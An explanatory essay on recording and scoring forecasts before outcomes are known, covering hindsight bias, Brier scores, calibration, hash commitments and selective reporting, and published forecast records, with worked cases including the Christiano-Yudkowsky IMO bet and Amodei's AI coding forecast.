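# Pre-registering forecasts: recording predictions before the outcome is known

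## Why forecasts are recorded in advance and how they are scored

A pre-registered forecast is a dated prediction written down before anyone knows the outcome, in a form that other people can check later. Forecasting tournaments depend on these records, and websites such as PredictionBook and Metaculus store them. The aim is to find out how good a person's predictions are, which is hard to do from memory and nearly impossible when the predictions are vague.

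A complete entry has six parts: the event, its probability, the date of the forecast, a deadline, the resolution criteria and a judge. "A 60% chance that X wins the 2020 election", an example adapted from Holden Karnofsky's blog post *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions*, supplies the event, the probability and (implicitly) the deadline. The date matters because people sometimes edit their old predictions to make them look better, and Karnofsky links to evidence that a famous ESPN sports analyst had been doing this. The resolution criteria are written rules that specify what would make the forecast true and what evidence will be used, and the judge applies them. In the wager described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the two parties took most of their criteria from a Metaculus question and named a third person to adjudicate if they could not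 agree. A forecast resolves when the judge finds it true or false. If the criteria cannot settle the matter, the judge annuls the question.

Pre-registering a forecast means recording a probability for an event before the outcome is known, and the forecast need not be part of a study. Scientists also use "pre-registration" to mean fixing a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, so that they cannot pick the analysis that makes the result look best.

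### Hindsight bias

Once people know an outcome, they tend to remember having thought it more likely than they actually had. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published in a journal in 1975), Fischhoff and Beyth measured it using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union.

Before Nixon's trips, students at two Israeli universities gave a probability from 0 to 100% to each of fifteen possible outcomes per trip, for example that Nixon would meet Mao at least once, or that the two superpowers would agree on a joint space programme. The researchers did not mention a second round. After the trips, they asked the same students to fill in the questionnaire again with their original numbers, reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

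When the two questionnaires were two weeks apart, 67% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. This rose to 84% when the gap was three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they thought had not happened. For those, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, and a longer delay did not strengthen the effect.

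Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the median answers. On those lines, students who had forecast 40% remembered about 69% if they believed the event had happened, and about 32% if not. Some of that gap may be noise, since a student who carelessly wrote 40% for an event they thought likely would give a higher number on a second try anyway. Noise is a weaker explanation for the counts of students, because noise alone should move about as many numbers down as up.

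Misremembering a forecast can keep people from learning from it. The students' original forecasts had left them with some real surprises. By their own account, 10% of the events they had given no chance happened, as did 16% of those they had put at 5%. In the forecasts they remembered making, such surprises almost vanished. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen, and now remembers having said 50%. That person may resolve to be readier next time for 50% events, but will be just as unprepared for the next one they put at 30%. The LessWrong essay *Hindsight bias* quotes Fischhoff's later, more general point that people who underrate past surprises test their beliefs too weakly and find little reason to change them.

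*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports that the bias had featured in more than 800 scholarly papers and that researchers had found it around the world, in both young and old. Knowing about it does not seem to help much. In an experiment described in a chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), researchers briefed participants on the bias and told them to compensate for it, but the participants could not.

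A written record avoids the problem because the forecaster can look up the 30%, rather than remember it, and compare it with what happened. The benefit comes from going back to the record, since merely having stated a number gives no protection. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before the trips what they would have said, and found about the same distortion as in those who had made forecasts. Going back to the record helps only if someone can check the entries. The CIA chapter's author found few checkable entries when trying to repeat the experiment on intelligence analysts, because the agency's estimates rarely included numerical probabilities and often nobody could say for certain whether the predicted event had occurred.

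### Credibility and disputes

A record helps forecasters learn, lets other people judge their credibility, and gives two people who disagree something to test. Karnofsky thinks a forecaster's past accuracy is evidence that they can be trusted in future. By contrast, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* describes a financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing, does not say when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Vague criteria make this possible, as does mentioning only the successes. The post mainly argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, implied he had a fine forecasting record when he did not. It does credit him for a couple of bets, including one with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

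That bet shows how a record can turn a broad argument into a test, though the test may be small. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and in November 2021 they looked for a nearer event on which their expectations differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts of whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave his own probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated the second figure as exactly 16%.

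Both men, then, thought a gold medal unlikely. What an outcome can do is shift a reader's odds between them, and it does so by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

odds after = odds before × (Yudkowsky's probability of the outcome ÷ Christiano's)

If an AI wins gold, the ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and one who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him, but by 2 to 1. If no AI wins, the ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.91, and a reader who had trusted them equally should favour Christiano with only 52% confidence. Christiano made the same calculation in advance. He wrote that Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit (a doubling of the odds) if an AI won, and that he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if none did. He also urged Yudkowsky to give a higher probability if he wanted to claim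 more credit later. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, a gold medal would have multiplied the odds in his favour by five.

The forecast still took a lot of judgment to score. Traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, argued over whether a gold-level score on the 2024 problems would count if it was achieved after that year's contest. Christiano said that by then he would judge only on the 2025 contest. Before the 2025 contest, he posted detailed rules on the market's page: no partial credit, four and a half hours for each day's problems, no changes to the system once the problems were out, and no choosing the best of a hundred attempts.

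In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 out of 42 points (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). IMO coordinators graded its solutions. OpenAI announced that its own model had solved the same five problems. Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold market resolved to yes.

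The forecast resolved cleanly but did not settle the larger dispute, and it should probably shift anyone's view of that dispute by less than a factor of two. Christiano had suggested that readers double the weight they give Yudkowsky, but one commenter on the 2022 post called that far too strong and proposed a factor of something like 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, and he moved his suggestion into a footnote. The event itself was also less informative than it sounded. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, while the sixth was far beyond them.

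### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast is weak evidence of whether someone's probabilities are accurate. If a person gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, they may have been wrong or just unlucky. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 80% of the events given an 80% chance should happen.

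The most common single score is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance and seven of them happen, each of those seven adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other three adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The sum is 0.28 + 1.92 = 2.20, so the score, which is the average over the ten events, is 0.22.

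If the forecaster had said 70% every time, matching how often the events happened, the score would have been 0.21 instead of 0.22. The ten points of overconfidence added 0.01, the square of the 0.10 gap. The remaining 0.21 arises because the forecaster gave the same probability to the seven events that happened and the three that did not. The same algebra explains why the score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

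Discrimination is the ability to tell events that happen from those that do not, and calibration alone does not measure it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Exactly one of the 100 becomes pope, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but plainly knew more. The second forecaster also gets the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

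Both of those scores are tiny, which is a reason to be wary of comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions. Someone who knows only how often an event of a given kind happens will average 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues consider a set made up of half of each. A forecaster who calls every rare event perfectly but knows nothing special about the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score to 0.15 scores about 0.10, which looks clearly better. Which forecaster is actually better depends on which events one cares about, and the score doesn't measure that.

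### How many forecasts it takes

If only seven of ten predictions made at 80% confidence come true, that is weak evidence of overconfidence. Even if each event really had an 80% chance and the events were independent, seven or fewer would happen about 32% of the time.

For N forecasts made at 80%, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the observed frequency, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ N), or 0.4 ÷ √N. With ten forecasts that is nearly 13 percentage points. A difference is usually taken seriously once it reaches roughly two standard errors, which requires 64 forecasts for a ten-point gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, and 256 for a five-point gap. These numbers apply to each level of probability separately, so 64 forecasts spread between 10% and 90% are not enough. Even with 64 forecasts at the same level, if a forecaster's 80% events really happen 70% of the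 time, the observed gap will reach two standard errors only about half the time.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that evaluating forecasts takes a lot of data because each question shows only whether the event happened, not how probable it was.

This scoring assumes that the outcomes are independent, and often they are not. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. The result of the presidential election affects many of the answers, so someone who assumes one candidate will win will score very well or very badly on the whole batch because of little more than one guess.

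Even slight correlation between outcomes greatly increases the number of forecasts needed. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.01, the number rises from 64 to 176. At 0.05, two standard errors never fall below about 18 points, however many questions one adds, because the new outcomes are correlated with the old ones. Forecasting on unrelated subjects and over separate periods reduces this problem. For AI forecasters, which researchers often test on past events, Paleka and colleagues recommend several periods with different starting dates, so that the result of any one election is still unknown in only one of them.

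## Making a forecast checkable and a record complete

A Brier score is worth little if people cannot agree on which forecasts came true, or if the forecaster has left out the failures. Preventing these problems requires care in wording the forecast, proving its date, keeping the record complete and judging the outcome.

### Wording

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke about AI and jobs at a think tank in Washington. He said that the world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The Council on Foreign Relations published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). His forecast includes a number and a deadline, which is more than most public predictions have, but it leaves much unspecified.

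Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and "the code" could be Anthropic's, the software industry's or everyone's. He did not say whether to count only lines that engineers merge into a shared codebase, or also scripts that someone runs once and throws away. He also did not say who counts as the writer when an AI drafts a line and an engineer edits it. He gave no probability, although earlier in the same talk he had put "maybe 70 or 80 percent" on AI matching Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years.

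The verdict depended on how these gaps were filled. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assumed that Amodei meant Anthropic alone, which it considered the charitable reading. It estimated from public statements and private conversations that AI was writing something like 50% of the company's merged lines, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If every script that was at all useful counted, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The post used merged lines and judged the forecast probably false. Amodei had told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams, "not uniformly".

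Most other graders also judged that Amodei's forecast had failed, though they were not all measuring the same thing. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed. The LessWrong post *2025 in AI predictions* calls it false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. The Information, a technology news site, put the question to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whose answer began with an F. The technology blog post Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more favorable, saying that AI may well have been generating at least 90% of new lines by March 2026. It added that this share is misleading because much of the code is for software that nobody would otherwise have written. That verdict came six months after the deadline, so it supports the direction of the forecast but not its timing.

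Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. According to the footnote, company leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code, and the 80% figure is conservative, partly because the tracking has gaps.

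With that kind of definition, a checkable version of the forecast could have read:

> By 10 September 2025, AI models will be writing at least 90% of the lines Anthropic merges into its production code, measured over the previous 30 days. The forecast probability is 65%. A line counts as AI-written if a model produced its final text. Files that ordinary software generates automatically do not count either way. The judge will use a figure that Anthropic publishes with its method, and will annul the question if none appears by 31 December 2025.

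The 65% figure is Redwood Research's guess at what Amodei meant. If "three to six months" means even odds of success by about four and a half months, the chance of success within six months should be somewhat higher than half. The choice of probability affects the score, since a miss gives a Brier score of 0.42 at 65% and 0.90 at 95%.

A precisely worded forecast can still be about something unimportant. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI did write 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rewords Anthropic's larger forecast of "powerful AI" so that it can be proven wrong. It also notes that Anthropic employees were reporting speed-ups of only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of the committed code. A forecast about time saved would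 have been more useful, but harder to measure.

Vague wording is a bigger problem in long-range forecasts, because the forecaster may no longer be around to explain it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for old forecasts of ten years or more that could show whether such forecasting works. He concluded that they were often too imprecise to judge. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because it gives no standard of reliability, whereas a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in different decades, depending on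 whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to check if the evidence is missing. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers he had commissioned found two sources, but neither gave figures for that year, so they had to interpolate. Resolution criteria therefore need a fallback in case the source they name disappears.

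Even a forecast about a very large event can be too ambiguous to resolve. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* gives the example of Metaculus's question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. It argues that the question is far better defined than most people's predictions, yet had ambiguities that could have prevented it from resolving. The example is a response to people who say AGI forecasts don't need such precision because everyone will know when AGI has happened.

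### Dating

A public post with a timestamp is the simplest proof of a forecast's date, but it proves less than it seems to. Just before the 2014 football World Cup final, a Twitter account posted that Germany would win 1–0, that it would win in extra time, that Mario Götze would score and that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time. All four predictions came true, and the account presented them as proof that the match was fixed.

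The predictions from the Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup had real timestamps. But a timestamp proves only that someone made a prediction, not that they made no others. The statistician Thomas Lumley explains in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (2014) that anyone can post dozens of plausible predictions and delete the wrong ones afterwards. He allows two exceptions: a prediction that many people shared before the event, and a single prediction of something wildly improbable, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final. According to *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (Maloy, 2014), somebody took a screenshot of the account before its wrong guesses disappeared.

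A hash commitment lets a forecaster prove when a forecast was made without publishing it yet, which is useful if publication could affect the outcome. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the text changes the hash completely. The forecaster publishes the hash now and the text later. Anyone can then run the text through the same function and check that the hashes match.

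This needs two precautions. If the forecast is short, an outsider can hash every likely wording and see which one matches, so the forecaster should add a long random string to the text before hashing it and reveal the string at the end. The hash function must also make it practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In 2007 the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger showed how a weaker function can be abused. They announced that they had predicted the winner of the 2008 US presidential election with a PlayStation 3, and published a fingerprint as proof. They then explained in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007) that they had made twelve documents naming twelve different winners, with hidden data that gave all twelve the same fingerprint. This worked because they had deliberately chosen MD5, a hash function with known weaknesses.

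A secure hash function stops that trick but not a much simpler one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A person can seal all 1,024, each under its own fingerprint, wait for the outcomes, and reveal only the set that got everything right, which will have a genuine date and a matching fingerprint.

Readers need to know how many sets of predictions a forecaster sealed. If each set answers ten yes-or-no questions that are like coin flips, someone who seals one set has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect result. With 100 different sets, the chance that one is perfect is about 10%, and with all 1,024 it is 100%. The forecaster can address this by publishing a count of everything sealed, on a list named in advance so that the other 1,023 sets can't be hidden under other names. Once the deadline has passed, readers can count any entry that is still sealed as a miss.

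People often never reveal their sealed forecasts. In 2011 a LessWrong user posted the hash of a secret forecast (Quirinus_Quirrell, in *A sealed prediction*). One commenter pointed out that if the forecast was false, its author could just never mention it again. Nearly eight years later, another noted that the text had never appeared, and that they had seen many hashed predictions but none revealed. The commenter wrote that revealing a success now would be about as impressive as winning the lottery, given all the losing tickets.

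Some designs don't let forecasters choose whether to reveal a prediction. In *Sealed predictions*, George presents a website where users cannot delete a sealed claim and the software publishes it automatically on a date they set at the start. Users have to trust the operator not to decrypt claims early. *Predic-tweet*, a software proposal, also aims to guarantee disclosure, with the help of a notary.

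### Completeness

Deleting wrong guesses is the crudest form of selective reporting. Subtler forms can arise, even without dishonesty, when people choose which forecasts to make, which to score and which to discuss.

A forecaster can build a good record by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser's examples are a prediction that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years, and a 50% forecast that a fair coin will land heads. Someone who forecasts only coin flips will look very well calibrated. Having other people choose the questions helps, as does recording a baseline for comparison. For the baseline, Muehlhauser suggests polling broadly educated people on the same questions at the same time, or extending the existing trend.

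Scoring forecasts too early biases the results, because a forecast that something will happen by 2029 can come true at any time but usually cannot fail until 2029 is over. HN Predictions' *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* (2026), a site that grades forecasts from a technology forum, lists 4,045 forecasts with a 2029 deadline. By late November 2026, 162 of them had come true and seven had failed, a 96% success rate among those settled. The rate was about 42% for forecasts due in 2025, nearly all of which had been settled. The fair method is to wait until a whole batch has reached its deadline and then score all of it.

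Publicity also affects which statements readers see. Amodei's "absolutely true" reached many more readers than the qualification he added a moment later because, as Redwood Research notes, journalists focused on the first statement. Redwood Research holds Amodei mainly responsible because he never clearly corrected the record.

Outside ledgers log claims that forecasters never submitted for scoring. This makes it much harder for forecasters to hide failures, but the ledger's editors now choose which claims to include. AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had logged eleven and settled five, of which one came true. This is very weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, since cautious predictions are unlikely to be loud. HN Predictions is broader, with 14,035 forecasts from 670 discussion threads. It has graded 5,807 of them,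 of which 41% came true cleanly, but it covers only people who like to post predictions on one forum.

The editors of a ledger also have to fill in whatever the forecaster left out, which can change the claim. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades his forecast as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That is a reasonable test of the advice, but it doesn't show whether the software was better at reading scans. The ledger's only hit credits Yudkowsky with forecasting an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, though he had committed only to a probability above 16%.

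AI Prophecy Index (2025), another ledger, marks a claim right or wrong only when the public record is specific enough, and bases its hit rate on those claims alone. This is sensible for each claim, but a pundit who is vague whenever unsure could end up with a better hit rate than one who is always precise. Listing the unscorable claims next to the hit rate would make this visible.

### Judging

The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, keeps its failed predictions on record. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. The report leaves the original wording unchanged and gives a reason for every verdict. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025.

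The success rate depends on how partial hits are counted. It is 33 ÷ 69, or 48%, if they count as zero, and 57% if each counts as half. For the 2025 forecasts alone, with two hits, five partials and three misses, the same choice moves the rate from 20% to 45%. The survey's forecasters decide which results are partial, and they tell readers to treat those verdicts "with appropriate suspicion". Staff at grant-making organisations who score their own forecasts face the same temptation to be lenient. The survey's forecasters have been strict about deadlines, however. They marked as a miss their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, although they think it later came true.

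Neither percentage shows how well calibrated the authors are, because they attach no probabilities to their predictions. A 48% hit rate would be excellent calibration for someone who had said 50% each time and terrible for someone who had said 90%. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, since most of their predictions are of unlikely events. That is plausible, but without probabilities or a recorded baseline, nobody can tell how unlikely the events were. The wording is also occasionally imprecise. For example, their scorecard lists one of the open forecasts for 2027 simply as "AGI 2027".

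An independent judge removes the conflict of interest but still has to use judgment. AI Forecast Ledger writes a rubric for each claim and has two AI models check the verdict blind. That may catch careless grading, but the two models can agree on the rubric for Hinton's claim and both apply the wrong test.

When a forecasting platform annuls a question, it drops out of the forecaster's record. This is fair as long as annulment has nothing to do with the result. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true, which looks overconfident. If the judge annuls two of the three failures as ambiguous, the record becomes seven out of eight, or 88%, and the forecaster looks well calibrated. A platform can guard against this by fixing the grounds for annulment in advance and publishing every annulled question with the reason.

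Strict criteria reduce the number of such disputes but can produce rulings that seem absurd. The blogger Scott Alexander complains in passing that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria" (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). For example, if the rule for the 90% forecast were simply that AI must write 90% of all new lines of code, an AI that produced billions of useless lines would satisfy it, even though nothing Amodei was talking about had changed.

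The opposite approach is to write down the loose expectation and let a trusted person decide later whether it came true. Muehlhauser thinks this could work for almost any forecast but would often be prohibitively expensive. It also leaves forecasters guessing how the judge will read the question. A workable compromise is to state the question's purpose in a sentence, list literal criteria beneath it, and say which takes priority if they conflict. If a case comes up that the criteria don't cover, the judge should settle it before the outcome is known, as Christiano did before the 2025 olympiad.

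## What published forecast records show

Few organisations have published a scored record of the forecasts they use in their own work. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, is an exception. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, staff already relied on implicit predictions when they recommended grants, and writing these down would let them check later how accurate the predictions were.

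### Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy records predictions about its grants. The staff member investigating a grant writes an internal case for it, using a template with an optional table for predictions. Each row has a probability, a statement, a date and a space for the verdict (true, false or not assessed). Once Open Philanthropy approves the grant, the rows go into a database. The same staff member usually supplies the verdicts, when the grant comes up for renewal or after the prediction's date has passed.

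Some forecasts are easy to check, such as a 70% forecast that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Others depend on opinion. One gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, a preference the forecaster could presumably influence.

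By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due. They had judged 743 of these true or false, marked 115 as not assessed and left 487 overdue, so the published results cover 55% of the forecasts due. Prieto warns that the overdue forecasts are not a random sample, because many belong to active grants that might be renewed. Those grants may well have gone better than the rest.

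The average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. To see where that number comes from, one can group the forecasts by stated probability and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + outcome variance

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened.
- Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often a group's events happened and how often all the events happened.
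- Outcome variance is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all the events that happened.

Larger groups count more in the first two averages. Prieto's slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) give the values as 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

The outcome variance is close to its maximum because 382 of the 743 events (51%) happened. The miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Some of this is noise, because even a perfectly calibrated organisation would show about 0.002 with ten groups. The discrimination of 0.037 is low, since perfect foresight would score 0.25. Staff would have scored about the same by sorting the events into two equal sets, with 69% of the events happening in one and 31% in the other.

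Open Philanthropy's staff knew fairly well how uncertain they were, but had limited ability to predict which events would happen. Prieto reports a plausible explanation from a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser: people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but discrimination takes research, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto doubts that spending more time on each forecast would be worthwhile.

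The only clear exception to the good calibration was in forecasts above 90%, where slightly more than half of the eight events happened. If five of them did, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 4% of the time, assuming the events were independent. This is reasonable evidence of some overconfidence, but eight forecasts are too few to show how much.

A bigger worry is that staff chose and scored their own questions. Outside judges would help, but Prieto says that the grants can be confidential, the questions often require detailed background knowledge, and repeated requests for information could annoy grantees.

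### PredictionBook and long-range forecasts

Open Philanthropy's longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as its shorter-range ones. On PredictionBook, longer-range forecasts scored better than shorter-range ones.

PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, let people record predictions on any subject and follow their own calibration. Yudkowsky (2009) recommended it in *Track your calibration*, but expected users to struggle to think of good short-term predictions and to lose the will to continue when their results were discouraging. The site did not require strict resolution criteria, and anyone could judge a question. Its data from roughly the first thirteen years contain 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users. A third of those users made only one prediction, and 76 people made 68% of the total.

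| Time until the outcome | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column shows what users would have scored if events had happened exactly as often as they predicted. This score depends only on their probabilities and falls as those move away from 50%. It drops by 0.020 from the first row to the last, almost as much as the actual score. The long-range forecasts therefore scored better mainly because users gave more extreme probabilities, with about the same calibration. Users gave fewer high probabilities to distant events, so "almost certainly not" was probably a safe answer to many of these questions.

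The table therefore compares different questions, so it does not show that the distant future is easier to predict. Prieto suspects a similar effect at Open Philanthropy, where staff may avoid long-range questions that look hopeless. He also notes that accuracy fell for longer-range forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, and to a lesser extent on Metaculus.

PredictionBook's users also overestimated how likely events were to happen. The bias was stronger for longer-range predictions, perhaps because people hesitate to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to occur. The least active users were the most overconfident. Among those with fewer than five predictions, events given an 80–90% chance happened only 50–60% of the time.

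### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus writes more careful questions than PredictionBook and has its own staff resolve them. It publishes a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It has also published a "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from 50%.

In 2023 critics said the Metaculus community's forecasts were "near chance" on yes-or-no questions about AI, citing a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus staff replied that this figure covered only a small subset of the AI questions. On all 64 resolved questions, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182.

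The staff also argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. Even a forecaster who knows an event's exact probability will score worse than that, on average, if the probability is between about 30% and 70%. When the staff simulated outcomes assuming the community was perfectly calibrated, its forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. From this they concluded that nobody could call the community's forecasts close to random guessing.

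Good calibration doesn't show that a crowd beats chance, because a crowd that always said 50% would be perfectly calibrated if half the events happened. The score of 0.207 is a better reply to the critics, since it is clearly below the 0.25 that always saying 50% would score, though 64 related questions are not many. The critics' figure was also accurate for their subset. About 37% of the yes-or-no questions in that category resolved to yes, so someone who had known this and always said 37% would have scored about 0.23, slightly better than the community. Much of the dispute was therefore about which questions count as being about AI.

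The community did better on 88 AI questions that asked for a number or a date. The score for these works like an average of Brier scores over every question of the form "Will the answer be at most x?" The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for treating every answer in the permitted range as equally likely. Luck is very unlikely to explain that gap, but the baseline is easy to beat because anyone who knows something about a subject would think some answers more likely than others. The Metaculus prediction scored 0.103, so its extra weighting helped only on the other kind of question.

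A forecaster's score also depends on when the forecasts are scored. For Metaculus questions on all subjects that had resolved by March 2023, the community's Brier score was about 0.126 averaged over the whole time each question was open, and about 0.092 for the final forecast alone, when the answer is often nearly known. The first number is more useful to anyone using Metaculus to look a year ahead, though the score from a year before each outcome would be ideal.

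Building a forecast record on AI questions also takes a long time. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 such questions from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

Metaculus now also compares people with AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Choosing the bots carefully still mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

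A much larger study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, covers about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, over periods from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be the study's preprint, describes the data as contracts on prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes. It finds that the prices were well calibrated even early on, when little information was available.

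Sampling noise is a much smaller problem with a million outcomes than in Open Philanthropy's record. But forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated in one field, because overestimates in one area can cancel underestimates in another. Anyone deciding how far to trust a market on AI or war needs the results for that subject.

### Whether forecasters improve

Keeping a record is supposed to help people learn, and PredictionBook's data seem at first to support this. Users who made a single prediction scored 0.245 on average, while those who made more than 100 scored 0.153 (lower is better). The single-prediction users gave equally bold probabilities but were right less often. Overconfidence explains only part of the difference. Moving each group's forecasts towards 50% by the amount that most improves its score brings the single-prediction users to 0.220 and the frequent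 users to 0.152, which still leaves a wide gap.

Better forecasters may be more likely to keep recording predictions. Among users with more than 100 predictions, the last 50 scored no better than the first 50, and overconfidence did not fall. These users may have moved on to harder questions, which would hide some improvement. According to Prieto, Open Philanthropy's staff did not seem to become more accurate over time either, even though they had calibration charts. Neither record comes from an experiment, but they give little reason to think that logging forecasts is enough to make people better at forecasting.

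The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the project had over 9,000 participants and 600 questions. It trained forecasters, put them in teams, combined their forecasts and adjusted the combined probabilities. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

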